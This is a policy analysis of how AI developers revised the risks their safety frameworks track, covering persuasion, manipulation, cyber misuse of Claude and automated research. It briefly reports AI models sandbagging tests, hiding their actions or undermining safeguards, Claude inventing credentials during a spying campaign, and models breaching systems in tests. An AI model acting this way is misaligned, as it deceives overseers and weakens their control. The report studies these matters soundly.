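In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now meets the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. The model must enable this team to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists it would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must also be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

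A model that saved such a team six months of reading wouldn't meet this definition if the team still needed the specialist. The March 2025 threshold was about help for state programmes, so the focus has moved from how much a model helps to whether it removes the main obstacle. Anthropic says it made the May change to better track the threat model it is concerned about. Usage evidence could in principle have played a part. For example, if professional virologists were using Claude in place of a senior colleague, their usage would suggest which tasks depend on scarce expertise. But Anthropic doesn't say that it looked at such evidence, and its stated reason is enough to explain the new wording.

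The other two redefinitions were about automated research. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or progress itself. If AI let every researcher produce twice as many ideas but the company had no additional chips to test them on, progress might rise by only a quarter. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress. The clarification came from outside feedback about the policy's wording, not from evidence about how people use Claude.

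Further discussion led to the July revision, which ruled out cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic now compares progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

Customers have little to do with this. Anthropic can also meet the threshold before the acceleration happens, since a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this happened on 10 November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model didn't meet it. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement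 threshold*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic is considering another policy update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

### OpenAI's move to Research Categories

OpenAI's first list had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI kept cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, and made AI self-improvement its own Tracked Category. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to its Research Categories, along with two parts of autonomy, "Long-range Autonomy" and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation".

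OpenAI doesn't say which of its five criteria each of these risks fails. It describes its Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", and says it is still developing threat models and advanced tests for the others. So the most likely problem is that OpenAI couldn't yet describe or measure these risks well enough. For nuclear weapons, there is also a more basic argument that the hardest part of building one is getting the fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. OpenAI doesn't make this argument in its announcement.

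Usage records showing no incidents might have made OpenAI more comfortable with the change, but they would have been a weak reason for it, as they would be with any other rare catastrophe.

Three companies made similar changes to how they track autonomy risks within about six months. Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication in October 2024, DeepMind dropped its separate autonomy domain in February 2025, and OpenAI moved replication to a Research Category that April. The companies may have influenced each other, or their experts may have reached the same conclusion from the same research. It is hard to see what usage evidence could have prompted these changes, because few customers had AI agents at the time. OpenAI had released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, only in January 2025.

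### DeepMind's lower tier

DeepMind released version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026 without an announcement, unlike earlier versions, so readers have to infer its reasons from the text. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher reviews the changes and argues that the company could better justify its choice of thresholds.

DeepMind's two new Tracked Capability Levels require a proportionate assessment and response before a model reaches the level for severe harm. The first, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, covers nearly the same ability as the higher threshold but applies when the resulting harm would be significant rather than severe. DeepMind doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The second covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing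 and to understand its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. A model reaches this level when DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The GovAI researcher calls this definition vague and notes that it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

DeepMind also moved misalignment, previously a separate exploratory domain, into the same domain as AI research. The researcher presumes this is because the two have similar threat models and need similar protections.

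Law is more plausible as an alternative explanation here than it is for Anthropic or OpenAI, because DeepMind has no separate compliance document and legal duties are therefore more likely to affect its main framework. The GovAI researcher thinks the new version makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. The EU Code's requirement that developers address loss of control could help explain the stealth threshold, but not why DeepMind chose a lower tier to meet it. Nothing in the new tier suggests that customers influenced it, and it leaves out cyberattack and manipulation, where usage evidence would be easiest to find.

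### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

These four companies all published their first frameworks in February 2025 because they had promised governments they would. At a summit in Seoul the previous May, they were among sixteen AI companies that agreed to explain, before the next summit in Paris, how they would handle severe risks.

Meta's list of risks covered cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's also covered nuclear and radiological weapons and advanced autonomy. Amazon's was much like Microsoft's, but with automated AI research in place of autonomy. xAI, which makes the Grok models, grouped its risks under malicious use and loss of control.

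xAI's first version was a draft, and the company promised to replace it within three months. It took six, publishing the full version in August 2025 under the same two headings. Finishing a draft is enough to explain that revision.

Meta appears to have made a more substantial change. By the time it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it had replaced its earlier framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and its safety tests covered loss of control as well as the original risks. Evidence from real usage is unlikely to have prompted this addition, since Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind already had entries on loss of control and the EU Code names it. Meta's change therefore doesn't count as a case of usage evidence changing which risks a framework tracks.

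It is less clear whether Microsoft or Amazon has changed its list of risks since 2025. Without a dated change and a stated reason, we cannot test whether evidence from real usage prompted a revision.

### What a changelog can't show

OpenAI credits its 2025 revision to its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field". If "the field" means the people who use ChatGPT, this is the closest any of the three companies comes to acknowledging usage evidence in a revision of its list. But the phrase could equally mean what staff learned by applying the framework to real releases, six of which the same announcement mentions, including GPT-4o, Operator and GPT-4.5. When Anthropic used similar language about its first year, it published the lessons, which were about late tests and ambiguous rules. OpenAI didn't publish its lessons, so nobody outside the company can tell what it meant or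 which of the many changes the lessons affected. The change to persuasion is the most likely candidate, because OpenAI's investigators had been finding influence operations among its users.

Usage evidence can also influence a list without anyone mentioning it. For example, an Anthropic biologist might rewrite a threat model after reading reports of suspicious conversations, and the company could honestly describe the resulting change as threat modelling. The test would miss this influence because it can only detect influence that leaves a public trace. It might therefore fail to distinguish a developer that relied heavily on its misuse team from one that ignored it.

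Companies also have reasons to leave things out of their explanations. They may not want to teach attackers which methods worked, or admit that a released model did harm. They sometimes say more to investors, who can sue them over a misleading prospectus. UA.News reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it hadn't always noticed promptly when its model development sped up significantly. That is directly relevant to the research threshold it had redefined in July, but the changelog doesn't mention it, and outsiders can't tell whether it influenced the new definition. Laws that make developers justify their changes won't necessarily reveal more, because a reason as general as "to better track the threat model of concern" could count as a justification.

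The largest gap in the published record is changes that developers considered but didn't make, because changelogs show only differences between versions. If Anthropic's investigators proposed adding a risk last year because of something they found in Claude's traffic, and the chief executive turned it down, the published history would look the same.

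## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion while Google DeepMind began tracking manipulation?

OpenAI took persuasion off its list of tracked risks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later. People visibly attempt this kind of harm with released models every week, and OpenAI had been publishing reports on propagandists it caught using ChatGPT for almost a year when it dropped persuasion. These two decisions are therefore a likely place to find evidence from real usage changing a list.

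OpenAI used those cases to criticise its own persuasion tests seven weeks before it dropped the category, but it didn't cite them as a reason for dropping it. DeepMind credited its own research for its decision to track manipulation, which the EU Code of Practice had named as a risk two months earlier.

### How OpenAI defined persuasion

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) argued that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a volunteer talking to one voter at a time or a team polishing a podcast. It worried that once a model could match a given kind of persuasion, anyone could produce as much of it as they liked with almost no effort. OpenAI therefore defined each level of persuasion risk by the human effort a model could replace.

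| Level | What the model can match | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Cheap help for scams, biased journalism and get-out-the-vote campaigns |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
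| Critical | Nothing human: the model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. If a troll farm had used ChatGPT to write 10,000 comments a day in six languages, that would have been roughly the harm OpenAI predicted at Medium, so it would not have prevented release. Finding a hundred such farms wouldn't necessarily have moved the model to High, because the levels measured how persuasive a model was. OpenAI said that observed misuse would inform its ratings, but not how.

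Evidence from real usage probably wasn't why OpenAI began tracking persuasion. OpenAI described its risk categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for the catastrophes it could reasonably envision, and called its thresholds speculative. It published its first report on influence operations five months after those categories.

However, the beta gave usage evidence a clearer role in revising the list than the current framework does. OpenAI promised to monitor observed misuse for emerging threats it should track. Staff who wanted to change the framework had to make their case to the Safety Advisory Group and summarize the evidence for and against the change. If they followed this procedure for persuasion, OpenAI has a written explanation of why it dropped the category, but it hasn't published one.

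### Medium every time

OpenAI published its first detailed ratings with GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, it measured how much the model's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. The model did no better overall, but it beat the professionals in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI judged that the model's text had "marginally" crossed into Medium risk. Because a model's overall rating was its highest in any category, persuasion alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model.

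OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice Low after a study of more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78 per cent as much as human-made clips, and its conversations shifted opinion 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the model's conversations was 0.8 per cent, and the effect of its clips was slightly below zero.

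OpenAI used a different set of tests for its later models. The main one, described in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human evaluators graded the persuasiveness of replies written by Reddit users and by models on a scale of one to five. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated the probability that a random reply from the model would score higher than a random human one. A model no better than the average commenter would score 50 per cent. The reasoning model o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 80 and 90 per cent, and OpenAI reserved the description "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95 per cent.

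This test could show that a model had reached Medium, which is defined in terms of typical human writing. It is much less clear what score would have shown High, because writing a better reply than most Reddit users isn't much like swaying a country. OpenAI kept o1 at Medium partly because it didn't outperform top human writers.

Two other tests were games between models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been told it just received $100. With its safeguards on, o1 got a payment in 27 per cent of conversations but only 4 per cent of the money available, or about $15 each time it succeeded. OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 got paid in 57 per cent of conversations, mostly by asking for only two or three dollars. In MakeMeSay, a model has to trick GPT-4o into saying a codeword, and GPT-4.5 won 72 per cent of the time. These scores may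 be a better measure of GPT-4o's gullibility than of people's.

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives that model a Medium rating for persuasion, and GPT-4.5 received the same rating. There is some doubt about how reliable these ratings are. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi argued that the data in the o1 system card came from a different version of the model from the one OpenAI released, and that o1's scores on many of the safety tests were too low to take seriously. OpenAI itself describes its results as lower bounds.

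In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its levels to High and Critical, which made persuasion's run of Medium ratings less useful. To keep tracking persuasion, it would have had to either redefine High in a way it could test or keep a category that never triggered anything.

### Propagandists with small audiences

OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, described five campaigns. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* attributes them to groups in China, Iran, Israel and Russia, and describes most of the campaigns as very simple. The operators used OpenAI's tools to write and translate social media posts and comments, correct grammar and fix code. Some of the groups had run influence campaigns before, such as Russia's Doppelganger, whose members the US government had recently sanctioned.

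OpenAI's investigators rated the five campaigns on the Breakout Scale, and none scored above category two. The disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo devised the scale before he joined the company. It measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. A category one campaign stays within one community on one platform. A category two campaign either spreads between communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its starting point on any of them. Higher categories cover campaigns picked up by mainstream media and then by celebrities, and category six covers those that provoke a government response or a call to violence.

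OpenAI also said that its services didn't seem to have meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. In October 2024 it reported disrupting more than twenty deceptive operations that year, some of them cyberattacks, and said it still saw no sign that its models were helping people build viral audiences.

These findings are awkward for a category built around how persuasive a model's writing is. The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly the number it reaches multiplied by the share of them it convinces. If a campaign reaches 500 people and convinces one in a hundred, it has five converts. A model that is three times as persuasive would raise that to fifteen. The operators would do far better to find a bigger audience, and a language model doesn't supply one. (A government with money can hire real influencers who already have one.)

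So usage evidence gave a reasonable argument for taking persuasion less seriously. Influence campaigns are common enough for investigators to see how they fail, whereas a lack of past incidents is a weak reason to stop tracking engineered pathogens. But investigators study the campaigns they catch, and clumsy operators who reuse old accounts and websites are presumably easier to catch. The findings also concern posts that propagandists write for strangers, which is only one of the ways a model could persuade people.

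### What OpenAI said about its own tests

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* rated the tool Medium for persuasion and noted that it was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign, whose organizers would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. This argument is about how people would use the tool, which the levels in the beta did not account for.

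OpenAI then said it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. It said real risks go beyond a model's ability to write persuasive content and depend on how someone personalises, distributes and presents that content to people over time. It gave the example of influence operations it had detected on its platform, which "often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance", and linked to its October 2024 threat report.

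Shortly before OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, its staff publicly used misuse cases to question how the company assessed that risk. This is the strongest evidence that real usage influenced the decision.

This explanation is weaker than it first looks, because OpenAI said it was rethinking its approach to assess real-world persuasion risks better. If repeated exposure and emotional reliance are what matter, the natural next step is a longer test, perhaps one in which volunteers talk to a model every day for a month while researchers track their opinions. Instead, OpenAI stopped rating models for persuasion.

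An early version of the document seemed to connect OpenAI's persuasion research with its decision not to offer deep research through its API, the interface that lets other companies build a model into their products. TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet* includes OpenAI's correction that the wording was wrong and the two were unrelated.

### The removal and its critics

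When OpenAI announced the new framework, it said it would handle persuasion outside it, through its Model Spec (a document that sets out how its models should behave), its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

So OpenAI does mention the investigations in its announcement, but as a replacement for tracking persuasion. It says that investigators will deal with persuasion from now on, not that they found it wasn't a severe risk.

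The investigations weren't new either. OpenAI had listed them in February among its measures against persuasion risk for GPT-4.5, when it still tracked that category. In April it ended the persuasion rating before release, along with the rule that a model rated High couldn't be released to the public until safeguards lowered its rating. Investigators can close a propagandist's account, but only after the model is out. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* covers the first models launched under the new rules.

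Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change for Fortune under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. They quoted critics including Courtney Radsch, a director at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration. According to the institute's *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, she objected to the decision to stop assessing models for their power to persuade or manipulate before release. According to I-COM's *OpenAI*, a digest of the dispute, some safety experts were pleased by the company's openness, while others worried about weaker commitments and a race to the bottom.

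The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports dropping persuasion, even though it calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety and its new safeguards too vague to amount to a commitment. The post expresses little worry about models changing people's views, which was what OpenAI had concentrated on, and somewhat more about their ability to manipulate and deceive.

Removing the persuasion category also left OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering without a category, because the beta had put them under persuasion. Two of the new Research Categories cover models that deceive their developers, by underperforming in tests or by undermining safeguards. Neither covers a model that is good at talking a pensioner out of her savings.

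Under the three-part test, the evidence certainly came before the removal, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI relied on it. The February document shows staff using the evidence to rethink their tests, and nothing published shows anyone using it to justify removal. There are also good rival explanations. OpenAI adopted its five criteria at the same time and moved nuclear risk and most of autonomy off the full list too. Persuasion would have struggled to meet the requirement of sudden or irremediable harm whatever the investigators had found. Anthropic and Meta weren't tracking persuasion either. A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted to drop the category before a model reached High, but there is no direct evidence for this, and the ratings hadn't been climbing.

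It is therefore unproven that evidence from real usage led OpenAI to stop tracking persuasion. Misuse findings probably helped convince OpenAI that its tests were measuring the wrong thing, which would have made the category easier to drop. If so, usage evidence did influence which risks a framework tracks, by helping to remove one.

### Back under another name

Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation". Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 defined this as risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gave as examples influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

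OpenAI's investigators had been reporting these harms for two years, but the law explains the new entry better than usage evidence does. The EU Code requires the entry, and its definition also refers to the strategic distortion of human behaviour. California's law doesn't name manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the entry must come from the EU Code. OpenAI didn't add it to the Preparedness Framework.

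Evidence from real usage may have affected how OpenAI treats persuasion. The fullest defence OpenAI has published of its 2025 decision to stop tracking persuasion is that it prefers to monitor manipulation after release instead of testing for it beforehand. That preference is also consistent with what the investigators saw, since a campaign's reach is known only after someone runs it.

OpenAI says its approach is "exploratory" because manipulation is such a new area of systemic risk. That is slightly odd, since OpenAI had rated the risk on a four-level scale for more than a year.

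### DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind had a different view of how the harm would happen. The threshold it adopted in September 2025 applies to a model that can change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". DeepMind compares any resulting harm with a world without generative AI.

The words about interactions matter a great deal because a model that persuades people in conversation already has an audience, while a propagandist who uses a chatbot to write posts still has to find readers. Suppose a company with fifty million customers deployed a model that steered them towards a fraudulent investment, and one in a thousand went along with it. That would be 50,000 victims, without anything having to go viral. The Breakout Scale would be a poor measure of this, and the low scores that OpenAI's investigators recorded are weak evidence about whether it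 could happen.

Flynn and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's manipulation threshold "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research into the mechanisms that drive manipulation by generative AI. This probably refers at least in part to a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and other DeepMind researchers, who distinguished rational persuasion from manipulation and described how a model might do either, such as by building rapport or deceiving the user. Their work is conceptual, closer to threat modelling than to usage evidence.

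DeepMind had also done research that was much closer to usage evidence. In June 2024 Nahema Marchal and colleagues published *Generative AI Misuse*, a study of about 200 media reports of people misusing AI tools between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common goal was to shape public opinion, and most of the people used features that took little technical skill. The reports covered tools from many companies and didn't come from Google's own monitoring, so they were evidence about public harms from released models generally.

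This study may have influenced the threshold. Rasmi Elasmar and William Isaac, who co-wrote it, were later among the people DeepMind thanked for its experiments on manipulation, so the company had staff who knew the misuse cases well. But neither Flynn and colleagues nor the framework mentions the study. Its subject also doesn't fit the threshold very well, because many of the cases involved faked images, cloned voices and floods of posts aimed at third parties, while the threshold is about what happens to the person in the conversation.

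EU law is a better explanation for DeepMind's change. The EU Code named harmful manipulation in July 2025, Google signed it, and DeepMind adopted a threshold with the same name in September. The new framework also requires reviewers to ask whether it is adequate for managing "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act. DeepMind didn't credit the Code in its announcement, and its researchers were working on manipulation before the Code existed, so the law may have determined only the timing. Either way, the change doesn't show that evidence from real usage altered the framework. Some evidence of misuse came first, but DeepMind doesn't cite it, and its own research and the Code together explain the change at least as well.

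Now that the threshold exists, DeepMind can use evidence from real usage to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. For a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it can consider how often people have attempted the misuse and how severe the results were. If attempts were common, the safeguards would have to be stronger.

### Testing manipulation on 10,000 people

When DeepMind announced the threshold, a representative told reporters that the company had developed new tests using human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*). DeepMind published results six months later. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India.

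Researchers first recorded each participant's attitude to a question, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group got information without AI. Another talked to a model that researchers had explicitly told to manipulate them, and the third talked to a model that had only been told which way to steer them. The researchers then measured attitudes again, gave participants a chance to act on their views, and told them what the study had been about. Some studies used simulated investment decisions, and others looked at which dietary supplements people preferred.

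The researchers measured whether the model succeeded in changing what people think or do (efficacy) and how often it tried manipulative tactics (propensity, counted from the transcripts). Models used these tactics most when explicitly told to. Models were least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another.

This last result supports the wording of DeepMind's threshold, which refers to "identified" high-stakes contexts. If a model that can mislead investors isn't necessarily good at misleading patients, a single persuasion score like OpenAI's could hide large differences between contexts. But DeepMind then has to decide which contexts to identify, and a list drawn up by researchers might include finance and health but miss, say, custody disputes. Monitoring real conversations would be a sensible way to find such gaps, though King doesn't mention doing so.

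Choosing the wrong supplement in a study is far from severe harm, and King warns that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Ethical concerns limit how far researchers can go in testing for more serious harm. DeepMind is looking at how to test situations involving deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents. It says it already uses the existing tests on its models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

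### Models that out-persuade experts

A June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, provides the best evidence on how persuasive models have become since OpenAI stopped rating them. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

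OpenAI had rated o1 no higher than Medium partly because it didn't outperform top human writers. Debating and fundraising are different skills from writing, but that reassurance has plainly weakened. If the old scale were still in force, OpenAI would have had to decide in 2026 whether a model that beats expert persuaders counts as a "country-wide change agent". If it had said yes, it couldn't have released the model until it had suitable safeguards. It might well have said no, since persuasive skill has little effect on a country without a large audience.

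The donation result is harder to dismiss, because people gave up money, which is closer to the behaviour that scammers want. But it comes from an experiment in which the researchers supplied the audience, so it doesn't help explain why either company changed its list. Nor does it refute OpenAI's investigators, who studied campaigns that hardly anyone saw. It strengthens DeepMind's case for testing before release, since hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots directly.

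Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, works only if the company's investigators notice harmful persuasion. They are well placed to spot a troll farm, which leaves a trail of accounts, translated posts and repeated prompts. But if a chatbot gradually talks a customer into a bad decision, the conversation may look ordinary, and the customer may never complain because he thinks the decision was his.

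## Did the cyberattacks found in Claude's usage change Anthropic's policy?

Anthropic published far more alarming evidence about cyberattacks in 2025 than OpenAI has published about propaganda. It reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It then reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Yet cyberattacks aren't on the RSP's list of risks today, and they had a firmer place in the policy before these cases than after.

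### How the RSP has treated cyber operations

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had no separate threshold for cyberattacks. It defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It mentioned cyberattacks only as an example in its sketch of a later, more dangerous generation of models. In its early 2024 paper *Responsible Scaling Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, urged Anthropic and other companies to set separate thresholds for "cyber misuse" and "biological misuse".

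Anthropic partly added cyberattacks to its policy in version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024. "Cyber Operations" was the only item on its list of capabilities that "require significant investigation". Anthropic defined the capability as being able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and said the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". In the meantime, it would consult cyber experts, test its models before or after release, and consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber abilities. It planned to work out a threshold for a later version, but said stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary if defenders could use the same abilities.

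This entry was weak, but Anthropic had named the risk and tied it to testing, so it was tracking cyber operations in the loosest sense. Usage evidence doesn't seem to have prompted the entry. Anthropic said it chose its priorities using commissioned research, experts, forecasters, public research, other companies and internal discussions. Staff may have raised misuse cases in those discussions, but Anthropic doesn't mention any.

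Anthropic repeated the entry in versions 2.1 and 2.2, and in 2.2 the threshold was still "not clear at present". Version 2.2 was in force when the company disclosed both hacking campaigns.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped the list of capabilities under investigation and set no threshold for cyberattacks. The nearest entry covers automated research in "domains where fast progress could cause threats to international security". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, so a model that automated the design of cyberweapons might qualify. But Anthropic added that for now "our evaluations will focus specifically on AI R&D". The newest version, 3.4, keeps both phrases.

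| Version | In force | Status of cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sept 2023 to Oct 2024 | No separate threshold |
| 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 | Oct 2024 to Feb 2026 | Under investigation, with testing but no threshold |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | Since Feb 2026 | Neither a threshold nor under investigation |

Anthropic explained the February 2026 rewrite at length without mentioning cyber operations, so we have to guess why it removed them. It may have kept only the risks for which it could write a threshold. It had also made its definition of catastrophe stricter since 2023. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage would clearly have met the 2023 definition, but it's less clear that it would fundamentally destabilise global systems.

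A third explanation is legal. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence, to meet California's SB 53. Anthropic therefore already covered the risk in another document when it rewrote the RSP, which it wanted to reserve for "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most".

The compliance framework came out a month after Anthropic's report on the spying campaign, but SB 53 would have required Anthropic to cover cyberattacks even if nobody had ever misused Claude. The legislature passed the bill in mid-September 2025, at about the time Anthropic first noticed the campaign.

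### The two campaigns

Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign on 27 August 2025. It said a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including ones in healthcare, the emergency services and government. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic didn't give a percentage for Claude's share of the work, but said Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions.

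On 13 November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude in a spying campaign, which it said it had first noticed in mid-September. The group went after roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking operation.

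Several security specialists doubted this account. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that defenders normally use to check such a report and look for the same intruders. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. It acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery.

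The estimate of Claude's share of the work is hard to interpret even if it's accurate. If the spies chose the targets and decided when to go further, their 10 to 20 per cent of the work may have included most of what made the campaign dangerous. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the estimate by counting the steps.

The campaigns also only partly fit the RSP's definition. Version 2.2 was about "destructive" attacks, while the campaigns Anthropic described involved theft, extortion and spying. But the definition's examples included large intrusions that are hard to detect, and a group working through thirty targets with little human effort comes close to that. Anthropic could have used the cases to decide whether large-scale theft should count, or how much human involvement a threshold should allow.

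The attacks were also small compared with a catastrophe. If all 17 victims of the first campaign had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million. It would take more than 23,000 such campaigns to reach $200 billion. The cases did show that attackers would try to use Claude this way and that it was already good enough to be useful to them.

### What Anthropic changed after the attacks

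Anthropic's immediate response was to ban the accounts in both cases, notify the authorities and build new detection tools, including a classifier (an automated filter) for the kind of activity it had found in the extortion case. These changes to its safeguards are the clearest effects of the usage evidence, because Anthropic itself describes them as responses to the attacks, but they did not change the list of risks its framework tracks.

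Anthropic also kept testing its models' cyber abilities and publishing the results in system cards. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had saturated its existing cyber tests, meaning its scores were too close to the maximum to measure further progress. Anthropic removed cyber operations from the RSP later that month.

Access rules have changed more. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use Claude with fewer automated blocks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the program now has three tiers:

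- Defense Access is for organisations and researchers who investigate incidents, analyse malware or look for flaws in systems they maintain.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the tester has permission to attack. Individual researchers can't get it.
- Specialized Access is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government.

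Anthropic measured the effect of the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Under the settings for ordinary customers, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point during the attempt, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

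So with its filters off, a publicly available model could finish about two-thirds of these operations. OpenAI would consider a result like that when deciding whether the model had crossed a cyber threshold. Anthropic's RSP has no such threshold, though staff can still take the result into account when they design safeguards.

Customers in the program must let Anthropic retain data so that it can watch for misuse, with a temporary exception for some organisations that already had approval to use its strongest models without retention. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it would consider tiered access for models with advanced cyber abilities, ten months before it reported the first case. The 2025 attacks may still have sped up the program or influenced details such as the retention rule, since Anthropic could investigate them only because it had records.

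The list of risks still affects where Anthropic puts its effort. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of getting past its own filters more effectively than everyone in its bug bounty combined, hoping this would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers. The goal focused on filters against chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic had caught a state-sponsored group misusing Claude for hacking five months earlier. Anthropic completed the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons filters.

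(Anthropic also paused outside cyber testing for several weeks in 2026, as CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes, but it was responding to breaches by its own models during tests, not to usage evidence.)

### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it wouldn't release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them.

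Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests. SC Media describes it as able to identify severe software vulnerabilities automatically, and Anthropic learned this before any outside customer could misuse the model. Anthropic stated in the system card that the RSP hadn't required the restriction, which is consistent with version 3.1 of the RSP, then five days old, having no cyber threshold.

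Version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic remained free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate, even if the RSP didn't require them. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic attributed the change to readers who had found the earlier wording unclear, and it said the same had been true under version 3.0.

The restriction then produced more usage evidence. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated critical or high severity. These figures come from Anthropic, and they describe defenders who were allowed to examine their own systems, which is easier than breaking into someone else's. Still, they are direct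 evidence that the model could find tens of thousands of serious flaws in real use.

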